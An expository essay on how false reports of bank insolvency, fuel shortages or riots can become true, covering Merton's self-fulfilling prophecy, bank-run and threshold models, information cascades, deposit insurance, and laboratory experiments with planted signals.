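# When False Reports of Panic or Unrest Cause the Real Thing

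## What it means for a false report to come true

A self-fulfilling report is false when first made but becomes true because people act on it. The standard example is a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once, each partly because they expect the others to. False reports that petrol is running out, or that a crowd is rioting, might work in the same way. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton named the pattern and explained it with an invented bank.

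In Merton's story, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, finds two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, three days before payday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Merton insists that it was solvent all along and would have lasted many more years without the rumour.

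Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that "makes the originally false conception come true". Belief in a prediction can bring about the predicted event only if the event consists of what people do or depends on it. Astronomers' forecasts of the return of Halley's comet, for example, do not change its orbit. Similarly, a false report of an explosion might well cause a stampede or a fall in share prices, but it cannot cause an explosion, however many people believe it.

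Merton also noticed that whoever spread the rumour can point to the bank's locked doors and claim to have been right from the start, so the error goes on looking like knowledge. This makes it hard to collect evidence, because a false rumour about a sound bank and an accurate warning about an unsound one can both end with a failed bank. Merton could declare his bank sound because he had made it up, but someone has to show that a real bank was sound.

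### Four conditions

A false report comes true in four steps. The report appears, people who hear it change their minds about what is happening or what others are about to do, they act on the new belief, and their combined actions produce what the report described. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) describes a bank run one depositor at a time in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. The first believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. The second sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws too. Each withdrawal makes the belief more convincing to the next depositor.

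A depositor can also think the rumour is false and still join the queue, because the neighbours may believe it. Formal models of runs and riots start from this point.

People don't have to be gullible to act on a false report. Biggs points out that withdrawing from a sound bank wastes a little effort, while staying with a failing one may mean losing everything. As an invented example, suppose a trip to the bank costs a depositor $50 in time and trouble, and waiting would cost $100,000 if the bank failed. Going is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above one in 2,000, so even a depositor who thought the rumour had only a one in a thousand chance of being true would do well to go.

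For a false report to have come true, four things must hold:

1. The report was false when someone first made it.
2. People acted on it.
3. The reported event followed.
4. The event would not have happened otherwise.

This four-part test applies to every kind of evidence on the subject, from laboratory experiments to bank records and news stories. The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Biggs asks whether a bank would have survived if depositors had thought it was fine. If it would have failed anyway, their belief only reflected its fundamentals, meaning its real condition apart from what people believed about it. An experimenter can answer the question by giving the false report to one group and not to another, but a journalist who arrives after a run has no second group to compare.

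The soundness of a bank is also a matter of degree. If a bank has enough bad loans to sink it within a year, and a false rumour of immediate collapse brings it down in a week, the rumour seems only to have hastened the failure. Many real cases are probably closer to this than to the Last National.

The first condition is also hard to apply to unrest. Biggs gives the example of police who mistake an unruly crowd for a violent mob and attack it, and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the police's belief was false, because it is unclear what the crowd "really" was before they charged. Biggs avoids this problem by asking whether the crowd would have dispersed peacefully had the police held back, and for this reason he speaks of "false or arbitrary" beliefs. A report that a riot has already broken out at a particular place is easier to check. A report that a neighbourhood is about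 to erupt may be neither true nor false when it first circulates, and whether the case counts then depends almost entirely on condition four.

Biggs would add to the four-part test a requirement that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening, thinking that their belief reflected the facts when it helped to create them. This separates self-fulfilling prophecies from conventions such as driving on the left, which everybody knows hold only because others follow them. The distinction is sensible for theory but matters less for a bank, which loses the same money whether or not the depositor who withdraws it believes the rumour.

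### When the report does not come true

Suppose someone posts that the petrol stations in a town are about to run dry, though deliveries are normal. Drivers hurry to fill up, and by evening the pumps are empty. All four conditions hold, and the report has come true.

Suppose someone shares a fake picture of a shopping centre on fire. Fire engines set out, police close the road and the shops lose an afternoon's trade, but no fire ever breaks out. This is a false alarm, which is a false report that causes action or loss without the reported event happening. False alarms can be serious. Shoppers may die in a crush on the stairs, but the third condition still fails because the false report was of a fire.

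A false report can also prevent what it describes. Suppose someone falsely tells the police that two gangs are fighting in a market square. The gangs had planned to fight there at nine that evening, but they keep away because the officers who answered the call stay in the square. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside in a footnote. More than sixty years later, Biggs wrote that it had still attracted little attention.

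A false alarm and a prevented gang fight look the same to an observer, because in both cases the police respond to a report and no fight happens. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the gangs would have done if the police had stayed away. Perhaps most often, hardly anyone notices a false report or acts on it. Journalists have little reason to write about those cases, so a collection of well-known cases is poor evidence of how often false reports come true.

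### Why banks and petrol stations run out

*The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) describes how a bank works. It was published to accompany the economics prize for Ben Bernanke, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Savers want access to their money at any time, while people who borrow to buy a house or build a factory need to know that the lender will not suddenly ask for the money back. A bank meets both needs by taking deposits that it must repay on demand and lending most of the money out for years. This normally works because savers do not all need their money on the same day.

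When too many depositors withdraw their money at once, a bank has to call in loans early or sell assets quickly at poor prices, and the losses can destroy it whether or not the rumour that alarmed them was true. For example, a bank with $12 million in cash and $88 million in good loans that owes its depositors $90 million is solvent, with $10 million to spare. Suppose a false report that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw $50 million. The bank pays out its cash and must raise another $38 million by selling loans. Buyers who know it is desperate offer 75 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell about $51 million of loans. It is left with loans worth about $37 million and still owes depositors $40 million. The bank is now insolvent, as the report claimed, even though none of its borrowers defaulted.

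The share of cash in that example is close to the real one. US commercial banks held about $2.96 trillion in cash assets in March 2026, according to *Cash Assets, All Commercial Banks* from FRED, the Federal Reserve's economic data service. Their total assets were about $25.1 trillion, according to FRED's *Total Assets, All Commercial Banks*, so cash made up about 12%. A bank under pressure can raise more by selling government bonds or borrowing from the central bank, often without the sort of loss in the example, but no ordinary bank could pay everyone back on the same afternoon.

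Deposit insurance reduces the motive for running. The state promises to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. Someone whose $100,000 falls within the limit no longer stands to lose it, so the $50 trip is not worth making, however alarming the rumour. If depositors trust the promise, there is no run, and the Academy notes that in theory the insurance then never has to pay out. But it also notes that banks may take more risks when taxpayers back them.

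In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to a standard limit of $250,000 per depositor at each bank. According to the FDIC's *Your Insured Deposits*, the guarantee covers checking accounts, savings accounts and certificates of deposit, but not shares, mutual funds or crypto assets, even if the customer bought them at an insured bank. Britain's limit rose from £85,000 to £120,000 on 1 December 2025, according to the country's Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS, 2025). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2025), which sets that limit, also raised the temporary cover for large sums, such as the proceeds of a house sale, from £1 million to £1.4 million.

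Merton thought deposit insurance had almost solved the problem. By his figures, an average of 635 US banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the period around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after Congress set up the FDIC, the average was 28. This drop is weaker evidence about rumours than it looks, because Merton counted suspensions from every cause, Congress passed other banking laws at about the same time, and many of the weakest banks had already closed.

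About 39% of US bank deposits were uninsured at the end of March 2025, according to Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work?* The insurance limit is high enough for most households, but a business may keep its whole payroll in one account. Insured deposits stood at $10.76 trillion at the end of 2025, only slightly more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Estimated Insured Deposits*. Uninsured deposits then grew by $317.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while total domestic deposits grew by only $142.7 billion, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported from FDIC figures. *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) described a consortium of community banks that planned to offer cover above the FDIC limit, and sceptics who pointed to the spotty history of private schemes. For now, uninsured depositors have a reason to listen to rumours because they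 have the most to lose if a bank fails.

Shops and petrol stations have a simpler weakness. Storage costs money, fresh food spoils and an underground tank holds only so much, so owners keep a few days' worth of ordinary sales and rely on the next delivery. Ordinary sales are predictable because customers come at different times. Suppose a station has 1,000 regular customers, each of whom buys 40 litres every ten days. About 100 come each day and buy 4,000 litres in total, so the 12,000 litres the station keeps are enough for three days. Then a false report of a shortage brings in 600 customers on one day. Their tanks are half empty on average, so they buy about 20 litres each, and the station runs out by evening.

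When a false report of a fuel shortage sets off panic buying, fuel moves from the station's tank into people's cars. Drivers who filled up today will not be back for a while, so the shortage tends to end once deliveries catch up. A failed bank does not recover so easily. A riot does not depend on running out of anything, except perhaps available police officers, and a false report of one comes true only if it brings people into the street who would otherwise have stayed at home.

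### Rumour, disinformation and synthetic reports

A rumour is an unconfirmed claim that people pass along, and it may turn out to be true. Disinformation is a false claim spread by someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. An honest error is a false claim made by someone who believes it, such as a customer who sees a cash machine out of order and concludes that the bank has no money. One claim can be several of these in a single day. A fraudster invents a story about a bank, a worried depositor repeats it in good faith, and by evening it is a rumour that nobody can trace.

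The four-part test applies whatever the first speaker intended, because the bank loses the same deposits in every case. Biggs likewise counts deliberate deception as a self-fulfilling prophecy, provided the people deceived misunderstand what is going on. Intention does matter a great deal to courts and anyone drafting a law.

A synthetic report is one whose text, images, audio or video someone made wholly or partly with AI. The term describes only how the report was made, so a synthetic report can be accurate. It can also be disinformation, such as a fabricated video of a queue outside a bank, or an honest error, as when a chatbot garbles a news story and a reader passes the result on.

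In principle, AI changes false reports in four ways. They are easier to make, since a convincing picture of a burning street no longer takes a skilled editor. They can be more realistic. One person can produce far more of them. One person can also pass for many, which may be the most important change for panics. People sensibly give much more weight to five strangers who separately describe a queue outside a bank than to one stranger who describes it five times. With AI, a single author can supply all five accounts, each with its own name, writing style and photograph from a different angle. Readers may then conclude both that there is a queue and that many other people already know about it.

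Convincing fakes can affect how a report appears and whether people believe it, but they don't change how much cash the bank has or how much the station's tank holds. Familiarity with fakes may also make people slower to trust any picture, including a real one, which would make false reports less effective. Word of mouth was enough to convince the workers at Merton's bank, so it is not obvious that a lack of convincing fakes ever held such rumours back.

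## Theory: when beliefs about other people are enough

A sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect one another to withdraw. None of them needs to think the bank has made bad loans. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) proved this in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, with a model that economists still use as the starting point for work on bank runs. Diamond (2007) explained the model in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* with an example small enough to work through by hand.

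### A bank with two outcomes

One hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank puts the money into projects that pay back 2 for every 1 invested if they run to the end, but only 1 if the bank stops them halfway. Twenty-five depositors will need their money at the halfway point and the other 75 can wait, but nobody knows at the start which group they will be in. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end among those who waited.

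If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank stops 32 of its 100 projects to pay them. The remaining 68 projects return 136, so each of the 75 patient depositors gets about 1.81. The depositors like this arrangement because anyone who invested alone and then needed cash early would get only 1. In exchange, they accept a slightly lower average return, 1.68 instead of 1.75.

A patient depositor at the halfway point has to guess how many others will withdraw. If a fraction f of all depositors withdraw early, each person who waits receives 2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f).

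| Early withdrawals | Projects still running | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.0 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 48.8 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 28.3 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 27.0 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 10.4 | 0.69 |
| 79 | none | nothing |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the late payment falls to 1.28. Setting the formula equal to 1.28 gives 2 − 2.56f = 1.28 − 1.28f, so f = 0.72 / 1.28 = 0.5625. A patient depositor who expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw is better off withdrawing too.

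Economists call actions like these strategic complements, meaning that each person gains more from acting the more others act. In this bank, that holds only until about 78 withdrawals, when the money runs out. After that, a longer queue lowers each person's chance of being paid, so there is less reason to join it, and withdrawals become strategic substitutes.

Two expectations are self-fulfilling. If everyone expects only the 25 to withdraw, only the 25 do, and if everyone expects a run, everyone runs. Diamond notes that a patient depositor who expects 27% to withdraw will stay put, so a rumour that frightens two or three people does not start a run. A false report has to raise the number expected to withdraw from 25 to 57, and Diamond argues that this takes something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. For example, a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly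 could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect other readers to act on it. The trigger need not concern the bank, and Diamond and Dybvig's list of triggers includes a run at another bank and even sunspots.

A depositor can have reason to withdraw without being sure that a run is coming. Suppose she thinks that either everyone else will run or only the usual 25 will withdraw, and she cares only about the average payout. In a full run, the bank can pay 1.28 to only 78 of the 100 depositors, so withdrawing is worth about 1 on average and waiting is worth nothing. If there is no run, she loses 0.53 by withdrawing early, because she gets 1.28 instead of 1.81. She should therefore withdraw if she puts the chance of a run above about 35%. A report could be enough to make her withdraw even if she thinks that it is probably false and that most people will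 ignore it.

The bank could prevent runs by promising only 1 to those who withdraw early, since it could then always pay. But its customers would then do no better than if they invested alone. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that early access on good terms, which makes deposits useful, also makes runs possible.

How well this model matches history is disputed. According to a critique published by the Cato Institute, the theory of banking panics, including this model, is based more on myths about American banking than on the historical record. In this account, many people who withdrew money in 1933 thought their banks were sound. They expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar, and they wanted gold before he did. If so, the 1933 run had little to do with what depositors expected of each other.

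### Deposit insurance

Suppose a government guarantees both payments, 1.28 early and 1.81 late, however many people withdraw. A patient depositor then gets more by waiting in every row of the table, and so waits. Since this is true whatever other depositors do, a false report about them gives no reason to withdraw, and a run is no longer a possible outcome.

The guarantee has to be believable, because if everyone withdrew early, the bank would owe 128 and have only 100. In Diamond and Dybvig's version, the government covers the gap with a tax, which can fall even on people who have already withdrawn. A private insurer cannot tax, so it must hold reserves. If the government knows how many people will really need cash, it never has to collect the tax.

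Banks once used a cruder defence against runs, which was to suspend withdrawals. If Diamond's bank announces in advance that it will stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, patient depositors know they will still get their 1.81 if they wait, so they don't withdraw early. Any cut-off up to the 56th withdrawal works equally well. But if the bank does not know how many customers need cash, it may stop too soon. If 35 need it and the bank stops at 25, ten people with bills to pay have to wait for their money, a problem that insurance avoids.

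Real deposit insurance has a limit, and whether it prevents a run depends on how many depositors are above that limit. Suppose that 45 of the 75 patient depositors are fully insured and never run. If the other 30 all withdraw alongside the 25 who need cash, there are 55 withdrawals. Waiting still pays slightly more than 1.28, so the 30 have no reason to run. If only 40 are fully insured, withdrawals could reach 60, and a run becomes possible again. The share of uninsured deposits at a particular bank therefore matters more than the national average.

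### Small doubts and public news

The Diamond-Dybvig model has two possible outcomes but does not explain which will occur, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely a run is or how much difference a rumour makes. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, attribute this to two simplifying assumptions in such models, that everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is and that everyone is certain what everyone else will do. A global game drops both assumptions by giving each person a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the bank's strength.

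Their simplest example is about investment, but it also applies to a bank. Let θ stand for the bank's strength and l for the share of other depositors who stay. Leaving pays 0 and staying pays θ + l − 1. If θ is above 1, a depositor should stay even if everyone else leaves, and if θ is below 0, she should leave even if everyone else stays. If θ is between 0 and 1, she should do what the others do, and with perfect information either everyone stays or everyone leaves.

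Each depositor now gets a private reading of θ with a small random error. Anyone whose reading is below 0 leaves. Someone whose reading is just above 0 expects about half of the others to have lower readings, and many of those to leave. At best about half will stay, so staying would pay about −0.5, and she leaves too. Everyone can work this out, which gives people with slightly higher readings a reason to leave, and so on upwards. The same reasoning runs downwards from 1, where people are sure to stay. The two chains meet at 0.5, so everyone with a reading below that leaves and everyone above it stays. A depositor whose reading is exactly 0.5 expects half of the others to stay, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so she is indifferent between staying and leaving.

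Only one outcome is left, and the fundamentals determine it, but that outcome can still be a panic. A bank with a strength of 0.3 fails, even though every depositor would have been better off if they had all stayed.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, proved a similar result for the Diamond-Dybvig bank. A run happens if and only if the fundamentals are below a critical level. When fundamentals are very weak, depositors would withdraw whatever others did. In the wide range between there and the critical level, they withdraw only because they expect others to. Offering depositors more for early withdrawal raises the critical level, which makes the bank more prone to runs. Goldstein and Pauzner use this to reconcile two old views of bank runs, that they follow bad economic news and that they are failures of confidence, since both can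 be true of the same run.

False reports have less power here than in Diamond and Dybvig's model. A bank fails if it is below the line and survives if it is above it, and a lie told to one depositor doesn't change the outcome. A false report can bring down a bank that would have survived only if it changes what many depositors believe, including what they believe about each other.

A public signal can do this. It is information that people receive and know that others have received too, such as a story on the evening news. Morris and Shin add one to the game and ask when the single outcome breaks down. Let σ be the typical error of the private readings and τ the typical error of the public signal, so that a smaller figure means a more precise signal. Then calculate

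γ = (σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²).

If γ is at most 2π (about 6.28), there is always exactly one outcome. If γ is greater, several outcomes are possible for some values of the public news, and the one people expect again determines whether the bank survives.

Suppose the private readings have a typical error of 0.2. A vague public signal with an error of 0.5 gives γ of about 0.3, far below the limit. An error of 0.3 gives 2.9, which is still below it. An error of 0.24 gives 7.6, so several outcomes are possible again, even though the public signal is still less accurate than each depositor's private reading. If depositors then halve their private error to 0.1, γ falls to about 1.6 and the single outcome returns.

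Public news has an outsized effect even when there is only one outcome. In the middle case, with errors of 0.2 and 0.3, suppose the public estimate of the bank's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A depositor who combines public and private information sensibly lowers her own estimate by only about 0.03. But she knows that everyone else has seen the same news, so the lowest estimate at which staying is worthwhile rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. Most of the damage comes from what she infers from the news about the other depositors. Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier, and they suggest it explains why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

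A widely seen fake is a false public signal. A fabricated video of a queue outside a bank lowers the public estimate, and if the video is convincing, people also treat that estimate as precise. In Morris and Shin's model, depositors know how reliable each signal is, whereas people fooled by a fake overestimate its reliability. But depositors act on the precision they believe a signal has, so the model should still describe their behaviour. It also implies that a fake everybody distrusts hardly matters, because they treat it as a signal with a very large error.

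The effect of a fake also depends on whether people know that others have seen it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies the same kind of game to revolts and argues that personalised news feeds remove public signals, because no one can tell what anyone else was shown. If so, a fake that a million people each see alone on their phones may be less dangerous than one that far fewer people see together on television. A visible count of views or shares might reduce this difference.

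### Thresholds in a crowd

The depositors in these models are nearly identical and all decide at once. In a crowd, some people want to break windows but most do not, and each can watch the others before deciding. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must be acting before that person joins in. Thresholds differ because some people would gain more from a riot than others, or be hurt less by an arrest.

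In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

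Under his rule, if r people are rioting now, the number rioting at the next step is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower.

A false report can have the same effect as the missing person with threshold 1. If the second crowd, with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on to 99, hears that two people are rioting when there is only one, the two people with threshold 2 believe it and join in. There are now three real rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 3 to join, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A correction can prevent this only if it arrives before the two misled people act, because afterwards each of them can see two other people rioting, which meets their threshold.

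Small changes to the crowd defeat the same report.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Rioters with no report | Rioters after a false report of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 … 99 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 … 99 | 1 | 1 |

In the first crowd the report makes no difference, because all 100 people would have rioted anyway. In the third it brings in two people, but the riot then stops growing because nobody has a threshold of exactly 3. In the last it brings in no one, because nobody except the first rioter has a threshold of 2 or lower. A false report of more rioters would work on both the third and last crowds. In general, if a false report brings out at least as many real rioters as it described, it starts a riot of at least that size that continues after the report is corrected.

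The full riot of 100 depends on an unbroken chain of thresholds, which a random crowd often lacks. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to go first, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. So about half of them produce one rioter or none. A false report could supply the missing first rioter in some of these crowds, but the riot would often stop soon afterward at another gap in the thresholds.

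Small differences between crowds can still matter when thresholds are more realistic. Granovetter modeled a crowd whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. The number of rioters rose gradually to about six as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just above that point. Two crowds that look identical could therefore respond very differently to the same report, which makes it hard to predict which reports are dangerous.

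Friendships can also affect whether someone joins a riot. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man in a crowd of 100 will join once half the crowd is rioting, and 48 people have joined so far. He has 20 friends there, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. With that weighting, the rioting share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. By the same reasoning, a false report that a person's friends are already in the street should be more likely to make that person join than a report about strangers. But when Granovetter and his co-workers simulated friendships in the crowd with the missing threshold, the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

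### Following the people in front

Granovetter's rioters care how many others join because numbers make them safer. People also copy others because those others may know something they don't. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people who learn this way can all make the same mistake. A cascade is a chain of people who act because earlier people did. In an information cascade, they follow those people even when their own information favors a different choice.

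Suppose a bank is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each depositor has a private hint that is right two times out of three. They decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did but not their hints. The first follows her own hint. If she and the second depositor both withdraw, the third can infer that both had unfavorable hints. Even if his own hint is favorable, it is outnumbered two to one, so he withdraws. The fourth sees three withdrawals but learns nothing from the third, who would have withdrawn whatever his hint was. She is in the same position as he was, so she withdraws too, and so does everyone after her. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wrote with Omer Tamuz (2021), describes how a cascade starts once one action has been chosen two more times than the other.

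Honest mistakes alone can therefore cause a run on a sound bank. The chance is one in five if people follow their own hints when the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced. This is because two bad hints in a row (1/3 × 1/3) are a quarter as likely as two good ones (2/3 × 2/3), and a mixed pair cancels out.

If a fake depositor whom everyone takes for real pretends to withdraw before anyone else has acted, withdrawals start one ahead and the chance of a run rises to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5), or about 47%. Two fakes at the start make a run certain. If the same two arrive after two real depositors have decided to stay, they only cancel that lead, even if everyone reads their withdrawals as genuine bad hints, and the chance of a run returns to one in five. Once a run has begun, more fakes add nothing. So whoever controls the first few reports of an event has far more influence than someone who adds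 fifty later.

False reports that arrive late can still have an effect, however. If a hundred depositors have kept their money in the bank, 98 of them may simply have followed the first two, and anyone who understands this should not find the hundred much more convincing than two. A cascade of withdrawals can rest on just as little information.

People can also learn to expect fakes. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, studied a cascade model in which some participants always take one fixed action to influence the rest. They found that in some cases a larger share of fakes made the fakes' preferred outcome less likely. A natural explanation is that people who know fakes are common give less weight to the action the fakes are pushing. Someone spreading a false report may therefore persuade fewer people by inventing many eyewitnesses than by inventing two.

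### Half-empty tanks

Fuel shortages combine the bank's problem with the crowd's. A hypothetical town has 10,000 cars with 50-litre tanks, and each car burns 5 litres a day. The petrol stations sell 50,000 litres a day, receive the same amount in deliveries and keep 100,000 litres in reserve. On an average day the tanks are half empty, so the town's cars have room for another 250,000 litres.

A false report of a shortage leads some drivers to top up today. The stations have 150,000 litres to sell, including today's delivery, and the average driver buys 25 litres, so there is enough for 6,000 drivers. If no more than that come, anyone who ignored the report loses nothing. If more come, the pumps run dry and those who ignored it can't buy fuel. The tipping point of 6,000 is 60% of the town's drivers, and a driver who expects the queue to pass it is better off joining.

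A limit of 15 litres per car would let all 10,000 drivers buy some fuel, since they would use at most 150,000 litres in total. If drivers trusted the limit, they would have less reason to hurry. It resembles a deposit guarantee in this respect, but is weaker because a driver who needs a full tank for a long journey would still have a reason to worry.

### Where a false report should work

Together, the models suggest that false reports are most dangerous to banks, towns and crowds that are already near a tipping point. A very sound bank survives almost any rumour. A very weak bank fails even without one, so a rumour about it does not pass the fourth part of the test. A false report can decide the outcome for banks between these extremes. A large fuel reserve gives a similar kind of protection to a bank's soundness, as does a gap in a crowd's thresholds that the report cannot bridge.

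A report should also have a larger effect when people see it together, or at least know that others have seen it. This follows directly from the bank models. People must also be able to see the early rioters in Granovetter's crowd and the early choices in a cascade.

The third condition is time, though what people can check also matters. In Granovetter's crowd, a correction has to arrive before the first misled people act, and in Morris and Shin's game, better private information helps to restore a single outcome. Both suggest that a report does most harm when people have little time to check it. But in *Information Acquisition in Rumor Based Bank Runs*, He and Manela (2012) modelled depositors who hear a rumour about a solvent bank and look for more information. Those who learn little may wait for a while and then gradually withdraw. The search can itself expose the bank to a run, because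 depositors are trying to find out whether it has enough cash to pay them, and even a solvent bank may not. Public information about the bank's solvency can help, partly because it gives people less reason to investigate on their own.

A false report can have these effects only if people believe it, or believe that enough others will, and none of the original models explains why they would. Diamond and Dybvig's depositors simply change their expectations, Morris and Shin's receive inaccurate but honest signals, and Granovetter's rioters respond to the number of people actually rioting. To put a lie into any of these models, we have to assume that people treat it as they would the truth. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) similarly argues that the standard theory explains why depositors would want to run together but does little to explain how information reaches them. Experimenters have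 tested parts of the theory by planting signals in laboratory games and measuring how many people act on them.

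## Experiments with planted signals about what others are doing

Laboratory experiments can determine whether the event would have happened without the false report, which is the fourth condition of the four-part test, but they are not very realistic. Most of the participants who play depositors are students, and they play for small sums. Economists by convention do not lie to their subjects, so most of the signals were either true or openly random. The clearest tests of false information come from websites where people rate songs, comments and films.

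### Forecasts that carry no information

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, tested whether an announcement that carries no information about a bank can cause a run on it. Groups of ten people at Chapman University in California decided 50 times whether to withdraw their money or wait, and earned about $14 each. Before every decision, they all saw the same forecast on their screens, either that many people would withdraw or that few would. The instructions explained that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants what would happen.

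Arifovic and Jiang ran six sessions with each of three banks, which differed in how many of the ten depositors had to wait for waiting to pay better than withdrawing. A forecast of "many" withdrawals meant at least the number at which waiting stopped being the better choice, so anyone who expected the forecast to come true had a reason to withdraw.

| When waiting pays better | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
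|---|---|---|
| More than two of the ten wait | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| More than seven wait (four of six sessions) | 0.36 to 2.14 | 7.79 to 8.54 |
| All ten wait | 8.09 | 8.78 |

People ignored the forecast at the first bank, which never ran out of money. At the third, most people withdrew whatever the forecast was, and the bank ran out of money in 92% of the rounds with a reassuring forecast. At the middle bank, in four of the six sessions, people kept switching between waiting and withdrawing as the forecast changed, until the end. Although nothing else about the bank changed between rounds, it never ran out of money after a forecast of few withdrawals, but did in 71% to 86% of the rounds with a forecast of many.

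In the other two sessions at the middle bank, people followed the forecasts at first. But after some of the reassuring forecasts, withdrawals did not fall far enough for the forecasts to come true. After round 26 in one session and round 20 in the other, people stopped responding to the forecasts and kept withdrawing. Reassurance that fails a couple of times may therefore stop working.

These results support the theoretical prediction that false reports matter most for banks that are neither very sound nor very weak. In earlier sessions without forecasts, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu had found that banks generally survived if they needed half or fewer of their depositors to wait, and generally failed if they needed 80% or more to do so. At 60% and 70%, the outcome was hard to predict. Diamond's bank needs about 58% of its 75 patient depositors to wait, which puts it just below the unpredictable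 range.

The main limit is that Arifovic and Jiang trained people in six practice rounds, fixing the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. They did this because earlier researchers had found that people need such experience before they will follow a meaningless signal. In one experiment from 1993, people kept reacting to a blinking square on their screens after it had stopped predicting anything. A stranger's first false post about a bank has no such record of accuracy, though a hacked news account would. But people knew that these forecasts were random, and a report they believed might well have had more effect. One line of text was enough to cause runs at the middle bank, so it is not clear that a realistic video would have added much there.

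### Seeing someone else withdraw

In *Panic bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2017) designed a bank on which nobody should run. Its three depositors decide one after another. One needs the money and has to withdraw, while the other two can either withdraw or wait. If both wait, each gets 70 points. Withdrawing normally pays 50, and waiting alone pays 30. Each depositor can see what the earlier ones did, but not which of them had to withdraw.

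Suppose the second depositor is free to choose and sees the first withdraw. She can work out that the withdrawal is harmless. Anyone free to choose does best by waiting, so the first depositor was presumably the one who needed the money. The third depositor must then also be free to choose, and will wait after seeing her wait.

Kiss and his co-authors asked 156 people in Alicante and Valencia what they would do in each position. As the second depositor, 57.7% would withdraw after seeing a withdrawal, compared with 5.1% after seeing the first depositor wait. The researchers also asked 84 of the participants to say which depositor was more likely to have made that first withdrawal. Only 35% named the person who needed the money, 18% named the other depositor, and the rest thought the two equally likely. When the researchers combined the participants' choices into every possible group, the person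 who needed the money made 73% of first withdrawals.

This mistake can make withdrawing look sensible. About 9% of participants would withdraw as the third depositor after seeing one person withdraw and one wait. If the second depositor puts the chance that the first withdrawal was harmless at its true value of 73%, waiting is worth about 57 points on average, compared with 50 for withdrawing. If she puts that chance at 50%, waiting is worth only 48. However, mistaken beliefs may not fully explain the withdrawals. People who correctly named the depositor who needed the money withdrew less often, but the difference could be due to chance. People who particularly disliked losses were more likely to withdraw, while a general dislike of risk made no clear difference.

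Nobody in this experiment faked a withdrawal, but the second depositor could not have recognized a fake one. The participants stated their choices in advance instead of watching a queue form, and one withdrawal matters much more among three depositors than among thousands. Unlike these participants, real depositors can see the people queuing outside a bank but not the much larger number who have stayed at home, so they see mostly alarming behavior.

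### Runs at other banks

A false report about one bank could also harm another. Contagion means that an event in one place makes a similar event elsewhere more likely, beyond what any shared cause would explain. Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu (2017), in *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion*, tested whether bank runs spread this way when depositors know the banks are unconnected.

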